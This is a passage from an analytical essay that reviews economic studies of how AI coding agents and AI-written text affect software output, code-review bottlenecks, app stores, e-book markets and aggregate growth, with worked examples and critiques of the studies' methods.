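These cumulative gains combine results from different people. The autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025, so the researchers did not observe any group that gained 180%. The percentages are also averages over developers, not increases in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Similarly, interactive agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers but by 62% in the most active quarter. Weighted by the four quarters' earlier activity, total commits rose by roughly 70%, compared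 with the average gain of 109%.

The figure for releases may be too high. Demirer and colleagues credit a developer with every release from any project the developer committed to in the previous 12 weeks, so someone who starts contributing to more projects is credited with more releases even if no project releases more often. With interactive agents, projects rose by 26% and releases by 20%, so this way of counting could account for most or all of the gain in releases. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code but by 1% or less among adopters of GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex, although the margins of error are wide.

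To find out how much of the gain came from adopters being busy, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool that packages programs to run on any computer. Commits settled at about 23% above their earlier level. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so 23 points is an upper estimate of the bias. Subtracting it would leave 86 of the 109 points for interactive agents but only 13 of the 36 for autocomplete. However, earlier field experiments had found a 26% gain from autocomplete, which suggests that the true effect is closer to the measured 36% than to 13%.

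Among Claude Code's first adopters, the gain in commits fell after the first few weeks, held steady, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early autocomplete users saw no such rise in months when their model stayed the same. The later gains therefore seem to be due more to better models than to practice.

In an earlier randomized trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools. Random assignment makes this comparison more reliable than matching, but the trial predates the models behind the largest gains. The two studies also measure different things. A developer who finds it easier to start work with an agent could make more commits each week and still take longer over each task.

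### Where the estimate of 0.25 comes from

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with further work:

$$y_s=\left[\alpha_s\, y_{s-1}^{\rho}+(1-\alpha_s)\,e_s^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here y_{s−1} might be the commits that are ready, e_s the work of turning them into pull requests, and α_s the weight of the commits. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more commits can make up for less of that work. When σ is close to 0, the stage needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra commits are almost useless without extra work. If the output of one stage grows by a factor G_{s−1} and people do no more work at the next, the next stage's output grows by

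$$G_s=\left[\theta\,G_{s-1}^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where θ is the percentage rise in a stage's output when the output of the previous stage rises by 1%.

The researchers estimated θ and σ from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing lines of code. Starting from the 228% gain in lines, a factor of 3.28, they found that θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best reproduced the gains at the five later stages. These values make ρ equal to −3, so the number of files is predicted to grow by a factor of (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54, a gain of 54%. The same formula gives the growth at each later stage in turn. The last column of the table shows an alternative, discussed below.

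| Stage | Measured gain | Model with σ = 0.25 and 228% more lines | Model with σ = 1 and 80% more lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 33% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 22% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 10% |

With an elasticity of 0.25, the model predicts that even an unlimited supply of code would increase files by only 59% and releases by about 9%, hardly more than it predicts for autocomplete.

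Agents have already exceeded this limit. If interactive agents helped only with writing lines of code, the model would predict 58% more files and 9% more releases, but the measured gains were 187% and 20%. Demirer and colleagues reasonably infer that agents also help directly with later stages. The limit applies to tools that only write code, and it rises as AI takes over more of the work after coding.

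The estimate is uncertain because the model assumes that θ and σ are the same at every stage and that people don't shift their time to the stages that limit output. It also depends heavily on the count of lines, because the steep fall from 228% more lines to 51% more files is the main evidence for a low elasticity. Before adopting autocomplete, the average user in the sample changed more than 42,000 lines a week. That is more than anyone could type, so the count must include bulk changes, such as copied or automatically generated files.

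If the useful increase in lines was only 80%, an elasticity of 1 with θ = 0.7 would fit the later stages about as well, as the last column shows. With that elasticity, each stage passes on only part of the gain, but more code always produces more releases, without limit. The data therefore give good evidence that gains shrink between writing and shipping, but weak evidence for a ceiling or for the figure of 0.25. The researchers call the model highly stylized and its parameters suggestive. The estimate also describes how well more code can replace later work in one kind of software production, so economists shouldn't treat it as a general rate at which AI can replace people.

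### New apps and their users

A release may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in software stores and measured their use.

| Store | New apps a month before the rise | New apps a month in spring 2026 | Share of new apps with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 | About 100,000 | Rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | 42,000 | About 60,000 | Rose slightly |
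| Chrome Web Store | 5,000 | About 13,000 | Rose from 18% to 31% |

Google Play's figure had been falling since 2020, so its change was a modest recovery. The number of new Chrome extensions began to rise in 2024, before coding agents were common. A fourth store, SourceForge, showed no acceleration. The last column counts apps that, in their first three months, had fewer than ten ratings on Apple's store, about 100 downloads on Google Play, or about ten on Chrome.

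The number of new apps doubled, but their total use did not rise. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received over the next three months. The totals for Apple and Google Play were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, while Chrome's continued an earlier decline.

The new apps could still be valuable if they suited their users better than the old ones did. Demirer and colleagues reject this explanation because a growing share of new apps had almost no users. But the number of apps that find users can rise even as their share falls. For example, if monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share reaching ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number of apps with at least that small audience would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may therefore have found an app that suits them better, even though most of the extra apps failed.

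It isn't clear whether the extra apps are worse or whether people have no more time to find and use apps. More checking before release would help only if the apps are worse. Three months is also a short time for some products, since a tennis club that likes the court-booking app may wait until the next season to change systems. The stores also don't list private software such as Karpathy's dashboards.

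### What changed inside companies

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) studied commercial software development using data from Jellyfish, which makes software for tracking engineering teams. The August version of the paper covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026.

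Because the firms adopted AI at different times, those that had adopted it can be compared with those that had not yet done so. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and another in October. If the first completes 10% more tasks over the summer and the second 6% more, the estimated effect of the agents is 4 percentage points. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, works only if completed tasks would have grown at the same rate in both firms without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the date of adoption often depends on how long a firm's security checks and legal approval take. That assumption would fail if managers tended to introduce agents while reorganizing their teams.

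AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, raised lines of code by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved issues in Jira, a program for managing tasks, and completed epics, which are whole features or projects. A team normally resolves an issue once the code is in use. Neither measure rose significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimates ruled out a gain of more than 12%. Lines of code had risen by 30%, so finished work grew at most 40% as much as code did.

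If teams put more work into each issue, the issue count would miss some of the extra output. To test this, the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time. Firms might also have produced the same amount with fewer people. The study rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but engineering employment could have fallen by as much as 13.8%. Output per engineer may therefore have risen more than total output.

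Chen and Stratton published a revised version on 14 November. Woodruff (2026), who writes about software development, summarizes it in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| Agents' effects | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Resolved issues | Not significant; more than 12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |
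| Time for review | +49% | +56% |

The August figure for review time comes from the French article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, which also reports that requests for revisions nearly doubled. The November figure covers the time from opening a pull request to its approval, and the two versions may measure review time differently.

The August version had ruled out an estimate for resolved issues as high as the new one. The later data cover newer agents and were collected after firms had more time to adapt, but the sample of firms also changed, so the cause of the increase is uncertain. Either way, the claim that agents increase code without increasing finished work is now out of date. The gain in resolved issues was about 31% as large as the gain in lines of code (13.7/44).

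### Comparing the two studies

| | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopted AI | Individual developers | Whole firms |
| Code | Public projects on GitHub | Companies' own code |
| Final output | Releases; new apps and their use | Resolved issues and completed epics |
| Tools | Autocomplete from 2022, agents from 2025 | Assistants and agents in use up to August 2026 |
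| Gain in pull requests with agents | 65% (interactive agents) | 36% |
| Gain in final output with agents | 20% | 13.7% |

The figures for Chen and Stratton are from the November version. They should be lower, because a firm counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers rarely use the agent. If half the engineers use it and their output rises 60%, while the others' stays the same, the firm's output rises 30%. Public projects also include hobby work that a developer can start and release without permission.

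Releases and resolved issues are both imperfect measures of final output because they vary in size. A release can contain one small correction or a year's work, and an issue can be as small as the invoicing software's tax bug. Resolved issues are a better measure of whether a company finished the work it wanted done. Releases are closer to what outside users receive, but only the app stores provide evidence of use.

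The two studies' results are more similar for the later stages than their headline figures suggest. Interactive-agent users' gain in releases was 31% of their gain in pull requests (20.3/65.5), and the firms' gain in resolved issues was 38% of their gain in pull requests (13.7/35.7). Because the studies differ greatly in their developers, projects and methods, together they are better evidence for the general pattern of smaller gains at later stages than either is alone. The closeness of the two percentages could still be a coincidence.

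### Why reviews became slower

Code reviews could take longer because more pull requests arrive or because each one needs more work. A company can handle more pull requests by assigning more reviewers, but if the drafts are poor, it needs better instructions, tests or models.

Some of the evidence suggests a problem with code quality. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, the August version found that requested changes per pull request nearly doubled while pull requests stayed the same size. A longer queue wouldn't by itself make reviewers request more changes. The November version found 39% more comments per change. These results fit METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

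Review times show a similar pattern. Woodruff reports that pull requests waited 60% longer for a reviewer and that the review itself then took 59% longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms increased the labour spent on review by 43%, while pull requests rose by 36%. Reviewers therefore had about 6% more time for each pull request, yet approval took much longer, which suggests that volume was not the only problem.

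Reviewers may also have become stricter. Chen and Stratton interviewed an engineer whose company required senior staff to approve all AI-written code after such code had caused outages. A rule like this slows reviews even if the submitted code is no worse than before. More generally, reviewers may ask more questions when the person who submitted the code didn't write it.

Volume still matters because few people can review any particular piece of code. Reviewers already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews, compared with an expected 17.2% if firms had chosen reviewers at random. A firm can't quickly hire people with that knowledge. One junior engineer told researchers that only one senior colleague could approve changes on their project, and that this colleague looked at their work about once a week. Better drafts would need fewer rounds of correction, but each would still have to wait for that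 colleague.

AI has also removed a limit on how much code enters the process. Harjot Gill, chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to select ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineering time was expensive. Now, he said, anyone can turn an idea into code, so the selection happens during review. Gill has a commercial interest in this view, but the survey that CodeRabbit sponsored supports part of it. Half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI, while only 14% said their organizations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI code.

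Better drafts of code may not be enough to make teams ship faster. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the newsletter Confident Commit, reports on more than 22 million runs of automatic code checks in August 2026 by CircleCI, the company that publishes the newsletter. Code passed more often than it had earlier in the year, and developers repaired failures faster. But most teams still weren't shipping any faster, and on a typical day, 40% more checks were running on work that had not yet joined the main codebase. This suggests that unfinished work can pile up even as its quality improves, although passing more checks doesn't prove that the code is easier to review.

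Poor drafts and stricter reviewers probably explain most of the extra comments and revisions, while the shortage of people who know the code explains much of the waiting. AI reviewers have not solved either problem. By November, 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

The delay also has a benefit. Woodruff had expected overloaded teams to approve code without reading it properly, but Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, although many more pull requests were coming in. Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the faults and that companies would be wrong to remove the delay by simply approving more. This seems a fair reading, but as Woodruff notes, firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most, and the study has no data on outages.

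Making review faster without making it worse could greatly increase software output. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, if review continues to improve at its present pace, output rises by 58% over the five years to 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review improves as quickly as coding, output rises by 341% over the same period, or about 35% a year. The researchers chose the pace of improvement in each case, so the simulation is not evidence of how quickly review will improve.

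### A team that removed its delays

In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, Demirer advises companies to form smaller teams and move people to later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. He also suggests using AI to speed up approvals and other routine steps. In *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory*, Cate (2026), a chief technology officer, describes a small team that did something similar. The team's agents produce about two pull requests an hour, day and night, and the team releases about 50 a day. Cate spent two months looking for places where work got stuck, rather than trying to increase this number.

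Some work stalled when it was nearly done. Cate stopped adding new tasks for a while, which made the stuck work easier to see, and had the agents finish it. Large features stalled because nobody could track all their parts. The team now writes a specification for each large feature, has a person review it, and then divides the feature into small pieces. One Claude chat tracks the whole feature while other agents build the pieces. A switch in the program hides the feature from users until it is ready.

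The agents also had to wait for decisions. Their questions used to appear in a chat without context and often got lost. Cate now sees the questions in a list with suggested answers and chooses an answer to each, which the agents act on the next time they check. People elsewhere in the company have their own list of questions. Whoever requested a change can try it in a test version before customers get it.

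In mid-November, Cate expected the month's output to be roughly double that of September or October. Cate designed the changes, and the projection has no comparison team or data on whether customers used the new features. Cate doesn't define output, but reports that progress on large features increased without slowing down small fixes. The case is therefore weak evidence for a doubling, but it shows in detail how a team can finish more work by changing the process around coding.

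The team's daily release takes between 30 minutes and two hours. Even if people spent the full two hours checking 50 pull requests, each would get less than two and a half minutes. The team can work at this pace because people concentrate on the specification at the start, visual and database changes before release, and the finished feature on the test version. Agents and automatic checks handle much of the work between these steps, as in the long chains that Demirer, Horton and colleagues describe. A fault that none of these checks covers could still reach customers.

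New delays soon appeared. The automatic checks became too slow for the number of changes, so the team moved them to faster computers. Cate then started too many large features at once, and by mid-November the team still had not worked out how many it could handle.

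## From text produced to text read

The number of new apps doubled while their total use stayed about the same. Books allow a similar comparison for text, because Amazon's store shows how many titles appear and roughly how many people read them. The comparison is harder to make for articles because few websites publish their readership.

### Three times as many books

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, studied the roughly 10 million English-language e-books released on Amazon from 2020 to 2025. They searched the store by month and category and recorded the number of results. Monthly releases were about 100,000 until mid-2022 and had passed 300,000 by late 2025. In the busiest month of 2025, authors released about three times as many romances as in the busiest month of 2022, and nine times as many travel books.

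Amazon said its internal figures showed less growth but declined to share them, according to FlowingData's summary of a New York Times article. The search counts are approximate, since Amazon rounds large totals to the nearest 10,000. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports a separate count, in which self-published titles in the United States rose by about 40%, from 2.5 million in 2024 to more than 3.5 million in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel's total rose by 67% that year.

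They checked 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books for AI text with Pangram, the detector that flagged nearly all the prompted models' passages in the blind comparison of prose. They counted a book as AI if Pangram flagged any part of its preview.

| Year | New e-books | Share with AI text | Books without AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | Close to zero | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
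| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

AI books account for nearly all the growth. The table also helps assess Amazon's objection. If authors had released only 2 million e-books in 2025, and 53% contained AI text, releases without AI text would have fallen by about a quarter since 2022. That is possible, but authors already publishing before 2023 have increased their output since then. The abstract of the paper's current version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), describes these authors' output without AI as stable.

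Detector errors are unlikely to change this conclusion. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that, of the tools they tested, only Pangram could keep false alarms to 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy. Checking only a preview can still miss AI text later in the book.

### Worse on average, better in the middle

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of reader ratings to measure how much people used a book. Because older books have had longer to collect ratings, the researchers checked the counts in February and April 2026, estimated how quickly books of each age gain ratings, and projected every book's count to six years after release. In an earlier dataset that included estimated sales, the correlation between log ratings and log sales was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after about seven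 months. The measure is good enough to compare averages over thousands of books but is a poor guide to any one book, and the figures for late 2025 depend on a long projection.

AI books received 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month, and their star ratings were 0.2 lower on a five-point scale. As the share of AI books grew, average usage fell.

Yet the number of modestly used books rose. Suppose a category grows from 1,000 new books a month to 3,000. The 500th-best book moves from the middle of the list to the top sixth, so it can be better than the old 500th-best even if the average book is worse. Reimers and Waldfogel found this improvement at ranks below the top 200 in each category and month, but the top 200 were no better than before.

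The paper first used "quality" for whatever leads people to buy a book. The current version has "usage" in its title instead, which is sensible because a badly researched travel guide with an attractive cover may sell well. Star ratings partly correct for this, since disappointed buyers can leave low ones.

### Who writes with AI

Much of the gap between AI books and other books comes from differences between their authors. In eight smaller categories that Reimers and Waldfogel studied in more detail, more than 40% of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of those by earlier authors. Earlier authors whose books had attracted fewer readers were more likely to use AI.

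Among books released in 2025, those with AI text had 78% fewer ratings than those without it, but only 29% fewer than books without it by the same author. Most of the gap therefore exists because less successful authors use AI more. Even the 29% figure may overstate the effect of AI, because authors may use it mainly for the books they care about least.

The overall gap shrank from 89% in 2023 to 78% in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel think better technology is the reason, but the evidence is weak. The gap within one author's work fell only from 35% to 29%. That change is well within the margin of error, and it nearly disappears when the comparison allows for how many AI books the author had already written. More successful authors taking up AI could explain much of the rest of the overall decline.

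### What readers gained

To estimate the benefit to readers, Reimers and Waldfogel used a nested logit model, a standard way for economists to infer how much people value a set of products from what they choose. The value of book j to reader i is

$$u_{ij}=\delta_j+\zeta_i+(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here δ_j is the book's average appeal, which the researchers infer from its usage. The term ζ_i is the reader's liking for new e-books in general, and ε_ij is the reader's particular taste for this one. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how interchangeable the books are. Doing something else has a value of zero. If each reader picks the best option, the total benefit, which economists call consumer surplus, is proportional to

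$$\ln\left(1+\Big(\sum_j e^{\delta_j/(1-\sigma)}\Big)^{1-\sigma}\right)$$

The researchers calculated this for all of a year's releases and again without the AI books. Because new e-books are only a small part of what people could do with their time, the gain is roughly

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-a}\right)^{1-\sigma}-1$$

where a is the share of usage that goes to AI books. With σ = 0.443, a value from the researchers' earlier work on books, AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The last figure implies that AI books received about 12% of the usage of 2025's e-books, although they made up 53% of the releases. If books are more interchangeable (σ = 0.75), the gain in 2025 was 3.2%, and if they are less so (σ = 0.25), it was 9.8%.

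These figures come from the May 2026 revision. Reimers and Waldfogel's January version predicted a much larger long-run gain of "a quarter to a half". A later summary, NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), put the gain at roughly 5%, or 10% if releases stayed at their peak. Both estimates compared books from before and after language models arrived, whereas the May revision compares each year's books with and without those containing AI text. The current abstract describes the gain as modest and gives no percentage.

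The model can't produce a loss for readers because it assumes that sorting through bad books takes no time and that authors would have written the same other books without AI. The data therefore determine only the size of the gain. The percentage also applies only to the benefit from one year's new e-books, a small part of the benefit people get from reading.

### What happened to revenue per book

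A second study, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looks at the market from the writers' side. It uses a random sample of 14,419 self-published e-books in genres such as romance, mystery and science fiction, released between January 2023 and March 2026, and daily sales data from a major publisher up to June 2026. Pangram, an AI-text detector, scanned the full texts and flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the books. Those books earned 12.1% of sales up to 90 days after release, but their share of all sales in the sample had reached about 20% by spring 2026.

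Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling book therefore fell by 54%, an effect the researchers call dilution.

These multiples are weak evidence of dilution. The sample includes only books released since January 2023, so every book was new in the first quarter and most were old three years later. Suppose authors release 1,000 books every quarter, and each book earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter, the number of selling books has grown 13-fold but revenue only 3.4-fold. Revenue per book has fallen from $100 to $26, even though the release rate and what a book earns at each age have stayed the same.

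Comparing books at the same age avoids this problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared revenue up to 90 days after release for books from 2023 and 2025. Among books with no AI text, revenue per selling book fell in seven of the eight genres, so the fall wasn't only the result of adding low-earning AI books. In the eighth, fantasy and horror, it rose by 35%. AI text had reached that genre latest and least, which the researchers take as a sign that a general market decline didn't cause the fall in the others. This is suggestive, but revenue in one genre can rise for unrelated reasons. Revenue per book had also risen in 2024, when AI books were already spreading. The researchers describe the evidence as observational.

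They also found that books with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the fewest AI books, and about 63% in those with the most. Part of this drop is expected, since a catalogue with more AI books will usually have more of them near the top. The ranking also covers only the books in the sample, so a book in the top 25 may rank far lower in Amazon's whole store.

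| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | E-books in all categories, 2020–2025 | Self-published genre fiction, January 2023 to March 2026 |
| Text checked for AI | 1,000-word previews | Whole books |
| Measure of use | Reader ratings | Sales and revenue |
| AI share of books | 53% in 2025 | 20% |
| AI share of use | About 12% in 2025 | 12% |
| Main conclusion | Readers gained modestly | Each book earns its writer less |

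The shares of AI books differ partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books with almost no sales and required more AI text before counting a book as AI. The two conclusions are compatible because readers can gain from more choice and lower prices while each book earns less. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the overall effect on welfare is unclear. A writer's income can also rise as revenue per book falls, since two books that earn $600 each bring in more than one that earns $1,000.

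Reimers and Waldfogel found that usage of human-written books stayed about the same, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue from them fell. Lower prices could explain the difference, or an average over all categories could hide a decline in self-published fiction. Neither study settles whether AI books mainly add to total reading or take readers from other books.

### AI-written articles

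Articles on the open web had reached a similar AI share slightly earlier. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the search-ranking consultancy Graphite examined 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By November 2024, about half of new articles were mainly AI-written, and the share then levelled off. In a separate analysis, only 14% of articles in Google's search results were AI-written.

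Graphite used a less accurate detector than Pangram. It wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles and missed 0.6% of AI ones. If the detector flags a share m of articles, the true share t is

$$t=\frac{m-0.042}{1-0.042-0.006}$$

Correcting for false alarms lowers the estimated share of AI text from 50% to 48% among new articles and from 14% to about 10% among search results. The correction matters more for search results because AI text is rarer there. The remaining gap may exist because search engines favour older, well-known sites that use less AI. Also, an article can appear in search results without anyone reading it.

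Newspapers used much less AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026), Russell and colleagues ran Pangram on 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in summer 2025. Around 9% were partly or wholly AI-written, with higher shares at small local papers. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of human articles, those errors would account for only about half a percentage point of the 9%. Five of the 100 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

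These counts are more than a year old, so the shares may now be higher. They measure how many articles use AI, not whether newspapers publish more articles or whether people read more of them.

### Why reading doesn't grow with supply

AI makes text easier to write but does little to give people more time to read it. If a magazine's subscribers read 100,000 articles a month between them and the number of articles rises from 1,000 to 3,000, the average article goes from 100 readers to 33. Readers benefit only if they switch to articles they like better. New books also compete with everything already in print, since readers can still enjoy a good mystery from 1995.

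Ranking systems keep most bad text out of sight, but they can't rank a book well until readers have tried it. Suppose it takes ten readers to show whether a new book is any good, and readers are willing to try unknown books a million times a month. They can then test 100,000 new books a month. If 300,000 appear, either two thirds go untested or each gets about three readers, too few to judge it reliably. A good book by an unknown author may then go unnoticed along with the bad ones.

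Tuhin Chakrabarty describes a similar danger in *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (Rogelberg, 2026). He says so many AI books match the same search terms that a lesser-known author's book may not appear in Amazon's list of related titles. His study doesn't test this, because the researchers had no data on what Amazon recommended. They found that books with no AI text had a smaller lead in genres where more titles belong to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. Subscribers can try another book without paying extra, so they have less reason to avoid an unfamiliar title.

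Amazon does little to limit supply directly. It allows an author to upload three titles a day, or more than a thousand a year. Authors must tell Amazon if AI generated the text, but Amazon doesn't tell customers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a romance writer who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of at most about 250 per book. Sales that low can be a good return if a book takes a day or two to write rather than months.

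### The case for many cheap attempts

Nobody can reliably predict which books readers will like, so more attempts should produce more successes even if most attempts fail. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode about Reimers and Waldfogel's paper, Seth and Andrey call these attempts "shots on goal".

Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate the idea with 200,000 books whose quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI then raises the number of books to a million and lowers the average to −0.5. A book counts as good if it scores above 2 and outstanding if it scores above 3. The last two columns show a variant of their example that keeps the original 200,000 human books and adds 800,000 AI ones.

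| | Before AI | All books from the lower curve | Human books kept, AI books added | The same, with AI books less varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Good | 4,550 | 6,210 | 9,520 | 4,690 |
| Outstanding | 270 | 233 | 456 | 270 |

In the second column, the number of good books rises by more than a third while the number of outstanding ones falls. Making books easier to produce can therefore improve the middle of the market and harm the top, but only if AI books replace human ones. If AI books add to human ones, both numbers rise. So far, the evidence that established authors are publishing more favours this second case.

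In the last column, AI books have the same low average but a standard deviation of 0.7, so 800,000 extra books add only about 140 good ones and probably none that are outstanding. The argument depends on varied attempts, so the similarity of much AI prose weakens it. An author who asks a model for a hundred similar romances has made far fewer than a hundred independent attempts.

Some books with substantial AI text sell well. The most successful one in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample sold 80,431 copies in its first year and brought in $643,000. The top earners also drew more on existing books. Phrases found in only a handful of earlier books made up 45% of the text in the 50 highest earners with substantial AI text, compared with 38% in the 50 highest earners without AI text and 19% in prize-winning or nominated literary fiction. This suggests that AI may be better at producing new versions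 of what readers already like than at writing something original, though shared phrases are only a rough measure of originality.

Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace for creative goods and found that AI images crowded out non-AI images, but that the quality and variety of what people bought both rose. The book data give weaker support for the idea that more attempts produce better work, because the top 200 titles in each category haven't improved.

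Readers also have to find the extra good books. In the scenario where human books stay and AI books are added, the number of good books more than doubles, but someone choosing at random would have to try about 105 books to find one, up from 44. Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026) therefore calls the wider choice of middling books a modest gain, if readers can easily ignore the bad ones. Reviews, rankings and familiar authors help readers do this for novels, but they help less with an article about a single town, which may have only a few hundred potential readers and lose its value within a week.

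## How fast total output can grow

Readers' time limits how much of a growing supply of text people use. Writers' and editors' time limits the supply itself, for as long as each accepted piece needs some of it:

$$\text{accepted pieces} = \frac{\text{human hours available}}{\text{human hours per accepted piece}}$$

Suppose a magazine's staff have 6,000 minutes a week, and each article takes 600 minutes of their time. The magazine can publish 10 articles a week. If AI cuts the staff time per article to 60 minutes without harming quality, the magazine can publish 100, a tenfold increase. But if the time per article stays at 60 minutes, the magazine will still publish 100 articles a week ten years later, however many agents it runs.

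Economists call a one-off rise like this a level effect, and a lasting rise in how fast output grows a growth effect. A level effect can look like a growth effect while it is under way. If the human time takes ten years to fall from 600 minutes to 60, output grows by about 26% a year for a decade and then stops growing.

With a fixed staff, output can keep pace with computing power only if the human time per piece falls as fast as computing power grows. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li's November 2026 estimate for Epoch AI, puts the growth in capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. At 4.6-fold a year, 600 minutes of human time per piece would have to fall to 130 after one year, 28 after two and 17 seconds after five, which is too short for anyone to read a 3,000-word article. The time could keep falling only if each decision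 covered more and more articles, as when an editor approves instructions that agents reuse a thousand times, or if people stopped taking part in the work. Without people, output would equal computing capacity divided by the computing power that each piece needs.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips companies could make from 2025 through 2027 would run top agents for as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye compare only hours and leave open whether there will be demand for that much agent work. In the shorter term, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* expects a shortage of computing power if current trends continue. Neither a surplus nor a shortage of agents would change the magazine's output much if each article still took an hour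 of an editor's time.

### What unlimited software would add

A single product can become almost free without making the whole economy much richer. To see why, divide all work into two groups, software (X₁) and everything else (X₀), which together produce total output Y:

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}=\alpha_0X_0^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+\alpha_1X_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

The α's are weights, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. In a competitive market, the share of income that goes to software is

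$$s=\alpha_1\left(\frac{X_1}{Y}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

So the software term makes up a share s of the right-hand side of the first equation, and the other term makes up 1 − s. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, and the software term shrinks to zero as software becomes unlimited. If nothing else changes, only the other term remains, and the new level of output satisfies

$$Y_{\text{new}}^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}=(1-s)\,Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

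Jones and Tonetti (2026) derive this formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I* and apply it to software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If σ = 0.5, the exponent is 1, and unlimited software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Jones (2026) uses this example to explain weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writing that "we'd be just 2% richer with infinite software". If σ = 0.25, the exponent is 1/3 and the gain is 0.7%.

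The 2% figure is for unlimited amounts of what software does now. If agents wrote programs that took over bookkeeping or building design, those jobs' shares of income would count too. The example is therefore a good guide to what cheaper versions of existing software could do for the economy, but not to what AI that writes software could do.

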